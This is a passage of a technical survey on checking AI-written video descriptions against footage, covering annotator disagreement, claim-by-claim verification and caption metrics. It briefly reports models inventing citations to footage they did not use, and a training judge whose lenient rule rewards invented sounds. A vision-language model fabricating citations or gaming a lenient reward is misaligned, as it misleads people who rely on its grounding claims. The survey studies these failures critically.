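One way researchers have tried to get usable labels from people who disagree is to hire experts or train annotators closely. Liu and Wan did this for their 2023 study of video captions because earlier crowdsourced work had shown low agreement. Their three graduate students still agreed less about individual words than about whole sentences. Expertise can make annotators more careful, but it can also give them shared conventions. According to WikiVideo's appendix, the people who corrected the claims also matched them to the videos. They were researchers on the project, so they knew what the rules meant better than an outsider would. Their agreement indicates that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that an ordinary viewer would reach the same verdicts.

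Experts may also know how an event turned out. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference*, which collected new judgements on WikiVideo claims, told its annotators to treat each event as if it were still happening and gave them a shared background story. For Hurricane Irma, they were to imagine they were Florida residents watching the news. This should reduce disagreements caused by differences in knowledge, but the labels apply to that imagined viewer. Someone with less local knowledge might find less support in the same clip.

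A majority vote removes isolated mistakes, but it can also overrule the one person who saw the evidence. Suppose a detail is on screen for two seconds and each annotator has an 80% chance of noticing it. If they work independently, a majority of three will miss it about 10% of the time. If a single sighting were enough to accept the claim, the group would miss it less than 1% of the time, but it would also accept more unsupported claims. If each annotator has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting an unsupported claim, at least one of the three will do so 27% of the time, compared with about 3% for a majority. For brief details, it would be better to ask anyone who accepts a claim to record when the evidence appears, so that the others can look again.

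In *GenVideoLens* (2026), annotators judge various aspects of whether a video looks authentic or AI-generated, answering "yes", "no" or "N/A". Expert reviewers then decide the cases with low agreement and can see all the earlier answers. This helps them find what others noticed, but their verdicts are not independent. The final label doesn't show how divided the original annotators were. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, a measure of agreement among a group of annotators that corrects for chance.

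Another remedy is to let people say that they cannot tell. In VidOmni-Bench, Kim and colleagues offered the label "Unknown" and excluded sentences given that label from the evaluation. This avoids penalising a model where people could not decide, but it also removes some of the most ambiguous cases, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can recognise unclear evidence. *MiniVer-V* makes that test possible by keeping "insufficient" as a verdict.

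Annotators for VidOmni-Bench still disagreed even though they could choose "Unknown". Their labels matched 76% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement, so Fleiss' kappa was only 0.50. The researchers settled the disputed cases themselves. The paper's main text gives five annotators per sentence, while its appendix gives at least two. If a sentence had only two annotators and they disagreed, there was no majority, so the researchers would have decided more of the final labels.

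Rating how strongly a video supports a claim preserves more information than a yes or no. The annotators for *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* gave each claim a percentage and reached an agreement alpha of 0.712 in a pilot, though most of their answers were close to 0% or 100%. However, a score of 0%, like WikiVideo's "none", can mean either that the video contradicts the claim or that it contains no relevant evidence.

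The percentages are meant to reflect how much evidence the video gives for a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. If a clip ends while a coin is still in the air, the probability of heads is 50%, but the instructions call for a score near zero because the video contains no evidence of the result. Two annotators who agree about everything in the clip could therefore give very different answers if one judges probability and the other judges evidence.

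Averaging annotators' percentages can also hide disagreement. If one annotator is certain that a blurred figure is a firefighter and another is certain that it is not, their average is 50%, the same as if neither could tell and both answered 50%. Researchers could preserve the difference by publishing each annotator's answer alongside the average.

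## How is a description checked against the footage, claim by claim?

Claim-by-claim checking began with text. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a way to score passages written by language models, which is to split each passage into atomic facts and count how many of them a chosen source supports. For a passage y, the score is

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ I[K supports a]

Here A is the set of atomic facts in the passage, |A| is the number of facts, a is one of them, and K is the source. The term in brackets is 1 if K supports the fact and 0 otherwise, and Σ adds up these values. A model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answers, so a model that declines hard prompts or writes very few facts can score well.

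The score is always relative to K, so K could in principle be a video. But the method's assumptions are harder to meet with video than with text. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and the source's contents do not conflict or overlap. WikiVideo's annotators often disagreed about what a picture supports. A claim about a fallen spire counts as much as one about a smoky tree, even if the spire matters more. Clips of one event repeat each other, and a news report from the first hour may contradict one from the next day.

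There are practical obstacles too. In the MiRAGE paper, Martin and colleagues point out that FActScore and its variants check text against a single text source and ignore citations, whereas a description may draw on several videos and cite a different one in each sentence. Someone also has to decide which frames and sounds the verifier receives. Adapted to video, the full procedure has six steps:

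1. Split the description into sentences.
2. Drop the sentences that contain nothing a viewer could check.
3. Break the rest into claims that make sense on their own.
4. Choose the frames, sound and on-screen text to inspect.
5. Ask a verifier whether this evidence supports each claim.
6. Average the verdicts.

Few methods follow the list exactly. MiRAGE, for example, has no second step.

### Sentences with nothing to check

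The second step matters most when a model explains its reasoning as well as describing what it saw. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuRGAT, a benchmark in which models answer questions about videos, show their reasoning and cite timestamps. A sentence such as "Therefore, Option A is correct" doesn't describe the footage, so marking it as unsupported would be unfair.

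The filter keeps any sentence that describes specific content, including actions, sounds, on-screen text and the absence of an object. It drops sentences that contain only reasoning, general knowledge ("Cars are vehicles") or opinion and small talk ("I hope this helps"). The filtering model receives the sentence but not the video, so a sentence describing an invented event still goes on to the verifier, as it should.

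People disagree even about which facts are checkable. Wan and colleagues' two annotators agreed on only 73.7% of facts, and most disagreements arose because one annotator had missed a subtle checkable detail. The researchers kept every fact that either annotator had marked as checkable, including 216 that they would have discarded if both had to agree. The best automatic filter, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.2% against the human labels. Balanced accuracy averages the results for checkable and uncheckable sentences, so always guessing the more common label scores only 50%.

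The filter can change a score considerably. Suppose a description has eight claims about the footage, six of them supported, and two remarks about how tragic the scene is. Its precision is 75% if the filter drops the remarks. If the filter keeps them, precision is 60% when the verifier rejects both and 80% when it accepts both.

### Claims that stand alone

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) gives four requirements for a good claim: it should be indivisible, keep the meaning of the original, be worth verifying, and make sense without the surrounding text. In their instructions, Wan and colleagues split a description of a man with long dreadlocks, a pink shirt and a black vest standing at a microphone into five facts: his presence, his hair, his shirt, his vest and his position.

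A model makes each claim stand alone by replacing pronouns and vague nouns with what they refer to. Wan and colleagues allow it to use only information from earlier in the text. If a description reads "A man enters" and then "The doctor sits", the model cannot change the first sentence to "The doctor enters", because the word "doctor" appears only later.

*Molecular Facts* (2024) examines how making a claim self-contained can conflict with keeping it small. Suppose a description reads "A firefighter crossed the square. He carried a hose." To be self-contained, the second sentence becomes "The firefighter carried a hose". If the man was a police officer with a hose, both claims are wrong, although the description made only one mistake. Writing "the man" would avoid counting the mistake twice, but a verifier may not know which man to look for.

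*DecMetrics* (2025) questions whether replacing pronouns helps much, since a verifier can often infer the reference from context and the rewriting can introduce errors. Wan and colleagues found some benefit. With the rewriting step, Gemini 3 Pro's claims scored 81.8 for similarity to claims written by people, compared with 79.8 without it. Splitting a whole response at once, instead of one sentence at a time, scored 80.1. These scores measure shared words, so they don't show whether the verdicts improved.

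### What the verifier receives

Martin and colleagues tested verifiers on one frame every two seconds, resized to 256 by 256 pixels, so small lettering may be unreadable. They tested their main verifier, the vision-language model Qwen3.5, on text and video but not on sound. If only the newsreader's voice supports a claim, a verifier without the audio has no evidence for it and should reject it, even though the claim is grounded in the video.

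In MuRGAT, by Wan and colleagues, each citation in a description specifies whether the evidence is visual or audio and when it occurs, and the verifier checks that segment. This is a harder test than finding support anywhere in the video. In one example, two models reported a singer's introduction to a song. Gemini 2.5 Flash cited 0:06–0:07 and passed, while Gemini 3 Pro cited only 0:06 and failed because the singer's sentence lasts a second and a half.

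The verifier then answers yes or no, or gives a number. In Martin and colleagues' yes/no version, the verifier receives the claim together with the text it came from, which restores some of the context that splitting removes. Their other version uses CLUE, a model that estimates support on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts any score above 0.5 as support. However, in CLUE's instructions for written evidence, 40–60% means that the text neither confirms nor denies the claim, so a score of 0.55 would count as support despite falling in that range.

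### One video at a time, or all together

MiRAGE's basic precision formula, given earlier, averages the verifier's scores over the |C| claims in a description. Each score s(c, R) is the verifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the set of relevant videos R, taken together, supports claim c.

Few verifiers can take in several long videos at once, so Martin and colleagues also give a version that checks each video separately and keeps the best score:

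precision(C, R) = (1 / |C|) × Σ max s(c, d)

Here d is a single video in R, and max takes the claim's highest score across those videos. They use this version in practice.

Checking each claim against one video at a time takes more requests, but each request is much smaller. With 40 claims and eight videos, it takes 320 requests instead of 40. In a model with standard attention, which compares every part of the input with every other part, a single request containing eight videos of equal length needs 64 times as many comparisons as a request containing one, while eight separate requests need only eight times as many. Each separate request also needs less memory.

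The alternative is to use fewer frames. Martin and colleagues did this when they adapted an older text measure that checks a sentence against all its cited sources at once. They started at one frame per second and halved the rate until the videos fitted in memory. After three halvings, the verifier would get one frame every eight seconds.

Checking a claim against each video separately can miss support that is spread across several videos. For example, one clip might show Notre-Dame's spire standing beside a clock that reads seven, and another might show the spire gone at eight. Together the clips support the claim that the spire fell between seven and eight, but each supports only half of it. If each clip scores 0.4, the maximum is also 0.4, and the verifier rejects the claim even though the footage supports it.

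A claim that depends on more than one clip can sometimes be split into smaller claims that each need only one, such as "The spire was standing at seven" and "The spire was gone by eight." But a comparison, such as the claim that the crowd was larger in one clip than in the other, can't be split this way because checking it requires both clips.

Keeping the best score also gives an unsupported claim several chances to pass. If a verifier wrongly accepts such a claim in 5% of videos, and its errors are independent, it will accept the claim in at least one of eight videos 34% of the time. The true figure is likely to be lower, because the errors are probably not independent: the same misleading wording may cause the same mistake each time. Still, two descriptions are hard to compare if one was checked against three videos and the other against ten.

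The citation version of the formula narrows the evidence:

citation precision(C, D) = (1 / |C|) × Σ s(cᵢ, Dᵢ)

This version checks each claim cᵢ only against Dᵢ, the set of videos cited by the sentence the claim came from. D is the set of all these pairings of claims with cited videos. If a sentence about the spire cites a clip that shows only the crowd, the claim fails, even when another clip shows the spire falling. This version can also check the cited videos one at a time and keep the best score.

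A model could get around the restriction by citing every video in every sentence. Dᵢ would then equal R, and citation precision would be the same as ordinary precision. MuRGAT guards against this by also checking which cited segments a claim needs and lowering the score for any that it doesn't need.

Repeating a supported claim can also inflate precision. A description with three supported claims out of five has a precision of 60%, but stating one of the supported claims five more times raises it to 80%. Martin and colleagues recommend removing duplicates when calculating citation precision, and doing so makes sense for the basic formula too.

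They also suggest weighting claims by importance, whereas FActScore assumes that every fact counts equally. Their formula multiplies each verdict by a weight but still divides by the number of claims, so a description with two supported claims weighted 1 and 0.5 would score 75%. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give 100%.

### Why claims rather than sentences?

In the constructed clip of Notre-Dame from earlier, the spire falls and both bell towers survive. A model writes: "The cathedral was on fire, smoke drifted across the trees, the spire fell and both bell towers collapsed. The camera stayed outside." The first sentence makes four claims, and the footage supports all of them except the collapse of the bell towers. The second sentence makes one claim, which the footage supports.

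| | Supported | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Claims | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Sentence scoring marks the whole first sentence as wrong, so the model gets no credit for correctly saying that the cathedral was on fire. The score would also rise from 50% to 80% if the model wrote the same five claims as five short sentences. Martin and colleagues similarly criticise earlier citation measures for rewarding unnatural text made of short sentences with one claim each. They also found that claim-level scores agreed better with human judgements than sentence-level scores did.

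A verifier that checks a long statement without splitting it can be too lenient as well as too strict. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the system repeatedly treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it on evidence for only some of them. For example, a verifier that finds the fire, the smoke and the falling spire in the footage may accept the sentence without checking the towers.

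### What splitting can break

*The Warrant Gap* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, summarizes recent work showing that aggressively splitting statements into smaller claims can remove context and add noise. Splitting can lose information about causes and sequences. For example, "The spire fell before the firefighters arrived" might become "The spire fell" and "The firefighters arrived". Both claims could be supported even if the firefighters came first. *The Warrant Gap* keeps the smaller claims but scores the evidence for them again against the full statement. A video verifier could similarly check the original sentence after checking its parts.

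Splitting a description into claims can also distort statements about what someone said. Wan and colleagues tell the splitting model to remove phrases such as "The narrator states", and one of their examples turns a sentence about a video's claims into plain statements about product costs. This does little harm for a lecture. But if a witness shouts that the towers have collapsed while they stand in full view, the footage supports "A witness said the towers had collapsed" and contradicts "The towers collapsed".

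The splitting model can add information too. *DecMetrics* gives an example in which a model split "She held a role under John Major" into "She held a role in government" and "The role was under John Major". The original sentence does not mention government. A verifier could reject that detail and count it as an error in the description, even though the splitting model introduced it.

*VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, offers a rare estimate of how often splitting text into claims goes wrong. A manual review of 120 splits found problems in 11, or 9%. Five slightly changed the meaning, three left a segment only partly split, two left a reference unresolved, and one produced uninformative claims. Correcting the splits changed the scores for the affected segments by 0.07 on average, and by 0.006 across all 120. The small effect on scores is reassuring for text,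 but it may not carry over to video descriptions, which are full of positions, sequences and unnamed people.

Even a split without errors can affect the score. Suppose the singer with the dreadlocks was a woman, and the model called her a man but got everything else right. If the five facts are "A man is present", "The character has long dreadlocks" and so on, only the first is wrong. If each one begins "The man", a strict verifier could reject all five. With ten other supported claims in the description, its precision would be 93% in the first case and 67% in the second.

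No single level of detail seems to be best for splitting a description into claims. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), earlier studies found that splitting does not consistently improve verification across texts of different lengths and verifiers of different strength. The paper therefore adjusts the splitting based on the verifier's confidence, because confidence closely tracked accuracy in its experiments. This may improve the verdicts, but two verifiers could then judge the same description by different lists of claims.

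### What MuRGAT found

MuRGAT combines most of these steps. Wan and colleagues took ten questions from WorldSense, a benchmark that is mainly about recognising sights and sounds, and ten from Video-MMMU, which involves reasoning about lectures, charts and diagrams. Four models from 2025 answered them, and annotators checked the 80 responses, which averaged 25.6 facts each. The cited segments fully supported between 35% and 66% of the facts on WorldSense, depending on the model, and between 15% and 33% on Video-MMMU.

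The researchers then automated the process and ran it on 100 other questions from each benchmark. The overall score multiplies two parts. One is the share of checkable sentences that have a citation. The other, attribution, combines how often the citations support the claims with how often each citation is needed. Two of Google's models gave an instructive result on Video-MMMU:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
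|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Checkable sentences with a citation | 88.2% | 63.4% |
| Attribution | 64.5% | 67.3% |
| Overall score | 56.9 | 41.8 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that stronger models often answer from knowledge they already have and invent citations to match. The table only weakly supports this. Gemini 3 Pro's citations were slightly more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash's. Its overall score was lower because it left more sentences uncited, and an uncited sentence can still be grounded in the footage.

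The results for models that receive no sound are better evidence of invented citations. In one test, 31.6% of the citations from one of these models, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, were to audio. Molmo2 also receives no sound, yet the automatic check judged 45% of its 406 audio citations on WorldSense to be relevant. Molmo2 may have guessed the audio content from moving lips or subtitles. Grounding checks test whether evidence exists at the cited moment, so a citation can pass even if the model didn't use that evidence.

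To improve grounding, Wan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write a small program to gather evidence before answering WorldSense questions. Its overall score rose by an average of 9.6 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly fell by 7.4 percentage points.

The automatic scores correlated with the human ones at 0.86, compared with 0.58 for Gemini 3 Pro when it rated each sentence without splitting it. The high correlation comes mostly from the easier part of the task, measuring the share of sentences with citations, where it was 0.97. For whether the citations supported the claims, it was only 0.59.

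Wan and colleagues do not discuss a discrepancy between their human and automatic results on Video-MMMU. Annotators found that Gemini 3 Pro's citations fully supported 25% of its facts, while the automatic check on the larger set of questions found 71%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 33% and 69%. These figures are not directly comparable because the questions were different and the human sample was small. One of the two Qwen models also showed the opposite pattern. On WorldSense, the human and automatic figures for both Gemini models were within about five points of each other. The automatic verifier may be too lenient about charts and diagrams. Annotators could test this by checking some of the larger set.

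### What counts as support?

A verifier's instructions determine how it handles doubtful claims, and those in *StoryTeller* (Hahm, Dinh and Jin, 2026) are among the strictest. The system produces audio description, which tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening on screen in a film. One model proposes facts about each short clip, and a second decides which ones the system stores for later scenes. The prompt for the second model includes the rule "If ambiguous, inferred, off-screen, or not shown: reject." This strictness makes sense because one false fact in storage could affect the descriptions of many later scenes.

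A verifier with strict instructions may still accept false claims. Hahm and colleagues' verifier accepted 94.7% of 13,974 proposed facts. Nearly all of them may have been correct, since they were short statements about a few seconds of film. But annotators for VidOmni-Bench found errors in at least 24% of the sentences in an average model description, so a rejection rate of about 5% raises doubts about the verifier. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the facts were correct or the verifier was too lenient.

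Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) took a more permissive approach to sound in *OmniVideo-R1*. They trained a model to answer questions using both pictures and audio, and part of its reward depended on whether its captions matched the video segments it had selected. The judge, a version of Qwen3-VL, worked from the picture and was instructed to treat a description of sound as accurate if it was "contextually plausible given the visual scene". For example, a caption may say that people are talking if their mouths are moving.

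The rule keeps a judge that cannot process audio from rejecting every correct description of a sound. But it also rewards a model for inventing the sounds that usually go with a scene, which is the kind of guess a grounding check should catch. Chen and colleagues recognise that this stage of training relies too heavily on the picture, so they add a second stage that rewards the model when its answer with both sound and picture is at least as good as its answer with either one alone. That encourages the model to use the audio, but it doesn't check whether the sounds in its captions occur in the footage.

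Other instructions fall between these two or address a different question:

| Method | What the verifier should accept |
|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues | Facts that the clip clearly supports, with nothing ambiguous, inferred or off-screen |
| *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Visual facts that a viewer can observe directly |
| Wan and colleagues | Facts for which the cited segments contain clear and complete evidence |
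| Martin and colleagues, yes/no version | Claims that the video supports, with no rule for ambiguous cases |
| Chen and colleagues | Visual details that the footage supports, and sounds that are plausible from the picture |

Some methods distinguish between kinds of rejected claims. *DualFact+* (2026), which evaluates captions of instructional videos, combines a verifier's verdict with a separate test of whether a fact is visible. A rejected fact counts as a hallucination if it is not visible, and as a salience error (real but irrelevant to the task) if it is. This would separate a correctly described but irrelevant tree from an invented one.

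Suppose a description of a street scene makes ten claims. Six are plainly visible, two are ambiguous because the figures are blurred, and two are about shouting that seems likely from people's faces. Under Hahm and colleagues' rule, the description's precision is 60%. If the verifier also accepts plausible sounds, as Chen and colleagues' judge does, precision is 80%. If it accepts the two ambiguous claims as well, precision is 100%. Scores produced under different rules therefore cannot be compared. A 20-point lead for one model over another means little unless the same verifier checked both under the same instructions, with the same method of splitting descriptions into claims and the same kind of evidence.

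## Can one score judge a whole caption without splitting it up?

Some metrics take the video and the whole caption and return a single number. This avoids the mistakes that come from splitting a caption into claims, and nobody has to write a reference text. It also takes less compute, because a model can process the caption once instead of once per claim. However, a mostly correct caption can still contain a serious error, which a single number may not reveal.

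### How EMScore compares words with frames

*EMScore* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) builds a metric of this kind from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP turns images and text into embeddings, and is trained to give an image and its caption similar ones. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning no relation.

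EMScore averages two comparisons. One is between the embedding of the whole caption and the average embedding of the video's frames. The other works word by word:

precision = (1 / |X|) × Σ max cos(x, v)

Here X is the set of words in the caption, x is one word, v is one frame, and max picks the frame that best matches the word. This precision is an average similarity, not the share of claims the video supports. A corresponding recall score uses the best-matching word for each frame, and EMScore combines the two into an F1 score. Common words such as "the" get less weight.

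Shi and colleagues tested EMScore on VATEX-EVAL, in which people rated 18,000 captions for 3,000 videos from 1 to 5 for consistency with the video. Its correlation with these ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.23 without any reference captions. CIDEr, which counts shared phrases and gives more weight to rare ones, reached 0.17 with one reference caption and 0.28 with nine. But the ratings are a rough measure of grounding. Half of the captions came from other, similar videos, and raters still gave them averages of 3.8 to 3.9, close to the 3.9 to 4.0 for captions that models had written for the right video.

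For a second test, ActivityNet-FOIL, Shi and colleagues took 1,900 correct paragraphs and replaced an object in each with a similar one, such as a shirt with a shoe. EMScore gave the correct version the higher score in 89.5% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

### Why similarity is a weak test of truth

ActivityNet-FOIL tests only which of two captions scores higher, so a tiny difference is enough. Suppose a 20-word caption has "cat" in place of "dog", and the similarity between that word and its best-matching frame drops from 0.30 to 0.24. If nothing else changes and all words count equally, precision falls by 0.003.

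Score differences between videos can be much larger than that. In examples from the appendix to Liu and Wan's 2023 study, an accurate caption about skiing gets an EMScore of 0.649, while a caption about a toddler washing dishes gets 0.723, although all three of its sentences contain errors. Liu and Wan chose these examples to show how their metric improves on EMScore, so they don't show how often an inaccurate caption outscores an accurate one.

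CLIP is also poor at tracking how words relate to each other. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) reports that CLIPScore, a similar metric for images, gives almost the same score to "A man is walking into the room" and "A room is walking into the man". *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how similar a caption's embeddings are before and after an edit, in the version of CLIP that EMScore uses. The similarity was 0.943 after a change of colour and 0.992 after a change in the relation between objects. *Verbs in Action* (2023) reports that video models based on CLIP rely heavily on nouns, so verbs are a weak point too.

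EMScore also ignores the order of the frames. Reversing a clip doesn't change the average of its frames or which frame best matches each word. The caption "A man puts on a coat" therefore gets the same score for a clip of a man putting on a coat as for the reversed clip, in which he takes it off.

### What Liu and Wan found

Liu and Wan tested whether automatic scores track the errors in captions that models actually write. They sampled 200 videos of human activities from the ActivityNet Captions dataset and 100 cooking videos from YouCook2, then ran six captioning models on each set. (Their preprint covered five models per set, so its figures differ slightly.) The models were specialised and predate today's VLMs.

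Three trained annotators watched each video and rated every caption as a whole, from 1 for many severe errors to 5 for no obvious errors. They also marked each sentence as correct or incorrect and highlighted the wrong words. Liu and Wan combined the three annotators' labels by taking the median rating for each caption and the majority label for each sentence and word.

| | ActivityNet: share with errors | ActivityNet: agreement (alpha) | YouCook2: share with errors | YouCook2: agreement (alpha) |
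|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 81.9% | 0.750 | 98.3% | 0.781 |
| Sentences | 51.4% | 0.674 | 59.6% | 0.774 |
| Words | 13.5% | 0.583 | 16.5% | 0.710 |

Liu and Wan found errors in 56% of sentences across both datasets. Going by the word counts, an incorrect ActivityNet sentence had about three wrong words on average, so most of its words were correct. On ActivityNet, 38% of the errors were wrong actions, 26% were mistakes about people (such as their gender), and 20% were wrong objects. On YouCook2, 92% of the errors were wrong objects.

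Liu and Wan then calculated the Pearson correlation between each automatic score and the human labels. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. The figures for paragraph ratings were:

| Score | Compares the caption with | ActivityNet | YouCook2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (shared word sequences) | Human caption | 0.178 | 0.197 |
| METEOR (shared words, including synonyms) | Human caption | 0.204 | 0.411 |
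| CIDEr | Human caption | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| BERTScore | Human caption | 0.243 | 0.426 |
| EMScore | Human caption | 0.452 | 0.524 |
| EMScore | Video | 0.305 | 0.346 |
| EMScore | Both | 0.458 | 0.543 |

Word matching is no better on recent captions. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) had reviewers accept or correct descriptions of 196 short clips by six current models. BLEU-4 would score a randomly chosen accepted description above a randomly chosen rejected one 51% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which watched the clips and listed defects, reached only 56%, but its count included defects in a separate timeline that the reviewers' verdict did not cover.

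EMScore tracked the human labels better when it used a human caption (0.452 on ActivityNet) than when it used the video itself (0.305). The caption's writer had already interpreted the footage, and CLIP seems to compare two texts more reliably than a text and a picture, so the gap does not mean that a caption is better evidence than the footage. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) gives the example of an image of an orange square and a blue triangle. When CLIP matches a caption to that image, it tends not to distinguish which colour belongs to which shape.

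Scoring against a reference can also appear to work better for statistical reasons. In *DualFact+*, scores based on captions correlated better with human verdicts than scores based on video, partly because nearly all the video-based scores were high and so varied little.

### Training a metric on planted errors

Liu and Wan built their own metric, FactVC, by training CLIP further on captions with planted errors. They made additional correct versions of human captions by simplifying them or translating them into German or French and back. They then corrupted these captions by changing a person's gender or age, altering actions, and swapping objects, colours or numbers. They also added nonsense words and repetition to imitate the clumsy output of models at the time.

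The training had two goals. One was to make each video more similar to its own caption than to other videos' captions. The other was to make the correct version of a caption score higher than the corrupted one. The final formula is

FactVC = 0.25 × whole-caption similarity + 0.75 × word-by-word precision

It leaves out EMScore's recall, which is meant to measure coverage.

With only the video as evidence, FactVC's correlation with the paragraph ratings was 0.462 on ActivityNet, up from 0.305 for EMScore. On YouCook2 it was 0.408, up from 0.346. The planted errors explain only part of the ActivityNet gain. The new formula reached 0.349 with no extra training, and training only to match videos with their own captions raised this to 0.427. Adding the planted errors to that training raised it to 0.462. Training on the planted errors alone gave 0.239, which is worse than with no extra training.

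A correlation of 0.462 means the score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in human ratings, which is too little to judge a single caption. Averages over many captions are more useful. When FactVC used both the videos and human captions, it ranked the six ActivityNet models in the same order as the annotators did.

### Scores with explanations

Roy Dipta, Wu and Tripathi (2025), in *VC-Inspector*, replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, and trained it on captions with different numbers of planted errors. A language model listed the objects and actions in a human caption, then replaced a random selection with plausible alternatives, such as "truck" for "car" or "jumping" for "standing". The formula for the correct score is

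score = 1 − (changed objects and actions / all objects and actions)

The researchers converted this score to a scale from 1 to 5 by multiplying by 4, adding 1 and rounding. A caption with two of its five objects and actions changed scores 0.6, which becomes 3. They trained the model on 44,000 examples, with equal numbers at each score. The model also learned to name which objects and actions were wrong, so users get some indication of what to correct.

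Because of rounding, a long caption can contain errors and still get the top score of 5. If a caption has nine objects and actions and one is wrong, its score is 0.89, which becomes 5, the same as for a perfect caption. A caption with 40 objects and actions could have four wrong and still get 5.

On VATEX-EVAL, the larger, seven-billion-parameter version of VC-Inspector reached a Kendall's tau of 0.426 without references. The same Qwen model without the extra training reached 0.347, and G-VEval, a metric based on GPT-4o, 0.394. EMScore and FactVC both reached 0.23, so FactVC's advantage on Liu and Wan's labels disappeared on these broader ratings. The explanations seem to improve the scores as well as help the reader. When Roy Dipta and colleagues trained the smaller version without them, its tau fell from 0.380 to 0.343.

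The smaller version also chose the correct caption in 99.3% of ActivityNet-FOIL pairs. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the training captions also come from ActivityNet and contain the same kind of error (one object swapped for a similar one).

In *Rigel*, Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on 14,802 human ratings of video captions instead of planted errors. Using the video without human captions for comparison, the model reached a correlation of 0.636 with Liu and Wan's paragraph ratings on ActivityNet and 0.550 on YouCook2, well above FactVC. Adding human captions raised the ActivityNet figure only to 0.678, so Rigel depends on them much less than EMScore does. It scored 96.2% on ActivityNet-FOIL, below VC-Inspector. The main experiments on VC-Inspector do not use Liu and Wan's labels, so it is unclear which metric catches real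 errors better.

Rigel's score measures more than grounding, because its training ratings also cover how descriptive, relevant and fluent a caption is. It can also miss small errors. For an image of a sign that reads "crepes", it gave 0.78 to a caption that gave the word as "cremes". People gave that caption 0.42, partly because it also left out the background. Koyama and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors on VATEX-EVAL. In 88 of them, the metric gave too low a score to a caption that was accurate, used different words from the references or focused on something else. They attribute these low scores to the references' limited coverage, so a metric that takes the video as input can still penalise correct details if it also receives a reference.

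Some evidence suggests that a single overall judgement loses information. *QEVA* (2026) reports that its metric, which evaluates video summaries through a series of questions, correlated more closely with human ratings than a video model that judged each summary as a whole. That model followed the annotators' guidelines but had no special training for the task, so a trained judge such as VC-Inspector might do better.

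### Marking the wrong words

A model can mark the words in a caption that the video does not support, instead of scoring the caption. This keeps the caption whole and shows an editor where the problem is. Nakada, Saito and colleagues (2025) created a dataset for this task in *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*. They had two models write one-sentence captions for 2,000 videos, and annotators marked any words that the video contradicted or could not confirm. The dataset has 1,167 video-caption pairs, each with at least one hallucination.

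The researchers trained five video models on captions with planted errors and tested them on 500 of the human-annotated pairs. The best was VideoLLaMA3:

| VideoLLaMA3 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Marked words that were wrong | 31.0% | 68.6% |
| Wrong words that it marked | 1.6% | 34.3% |
| Words labelled correctly | 78.5% | 82.9% |
| Exact match with a marked phrase | 1.3% | 30.1% |

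The third row makes the model look better than it is. Judging from these figures, about 21% of the words were wrong, so a model that marked nothing would label about 79% correctly. Even after training, VideoLLaMA3 missed about two-thirds of the wrong words. Every test caption contained an error, so the experiment does not show how often the model would raise a false alarm on a correct caption.

Nakada and colleagues also compared planted errors with real ones as training data. They used F0.5, which combines the first two rows of the table but gives more weight to the first. VideoLLaMA3 scored 55.6% after training on 500 human-annotated examples and 42.5% after training on 500 planted ones. It needed about 5,000 planted examples to reach 55.8%. The researchers conclude that planted errors can outperform human annotation with enough data, but they compared different amounts of data. Matching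 the annotated examples took roughly ten times as many planted ones, perhaps because the annotated examples came from the same captioning models as the test.

### Are planted errors like real ones?

Planted errors are easy to produce, and their labels are perfect because whoever changes a word knows which word is wrong. But a metric may learn to recognise the changes instead of checking the video. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination tests for text, warns that performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to errors models make naturally.

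The errors used to train a metric can differ from those that captioning models make. Roy Dipta and colleagues changed only objects and actions in their training captions, and they acknowledge that VC-Inspector does not explicitly cover attributes, positions or the order of events. Khedia and colleagues found that current models also confuse the camera's movement with movement in the scene, for example by describing a pan as if the subject had moved. Training a metric on swapped nouns does not teach it to detect this error.

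Real errors can also be harder to find than planted ones of the same type. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DetailVerifyBench* with captions of 1,000 still images. Annotators corrected the real errors in captions by Gemini 3 Pro, and a language model then planted new errors in the corrected text. A second model read the result without the image, and the researchers removed any planted errors it spotted. The remaining planted errors should therefore have been hard to find without the image.

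The planted errors were still far easier to find. Gemini 3 Pro found 66% of the planted wrong words but only 10% of the real ones, and its F1 score fell from 0.64 to 0.10. GPT-5.4, which had not written the captions, also fell, from 0.45 to 0.07, so the drop is probably not just due to Gemini missing its own mistakes. The 37% of original captions that had no errors, where any marked word is a false alarm, may explain some of the drop in F1 but are unlikely to explain all of it. For misread text in the image, Gemini 3 Pro found 88% of the planted wrong words and 40% of the real ones.

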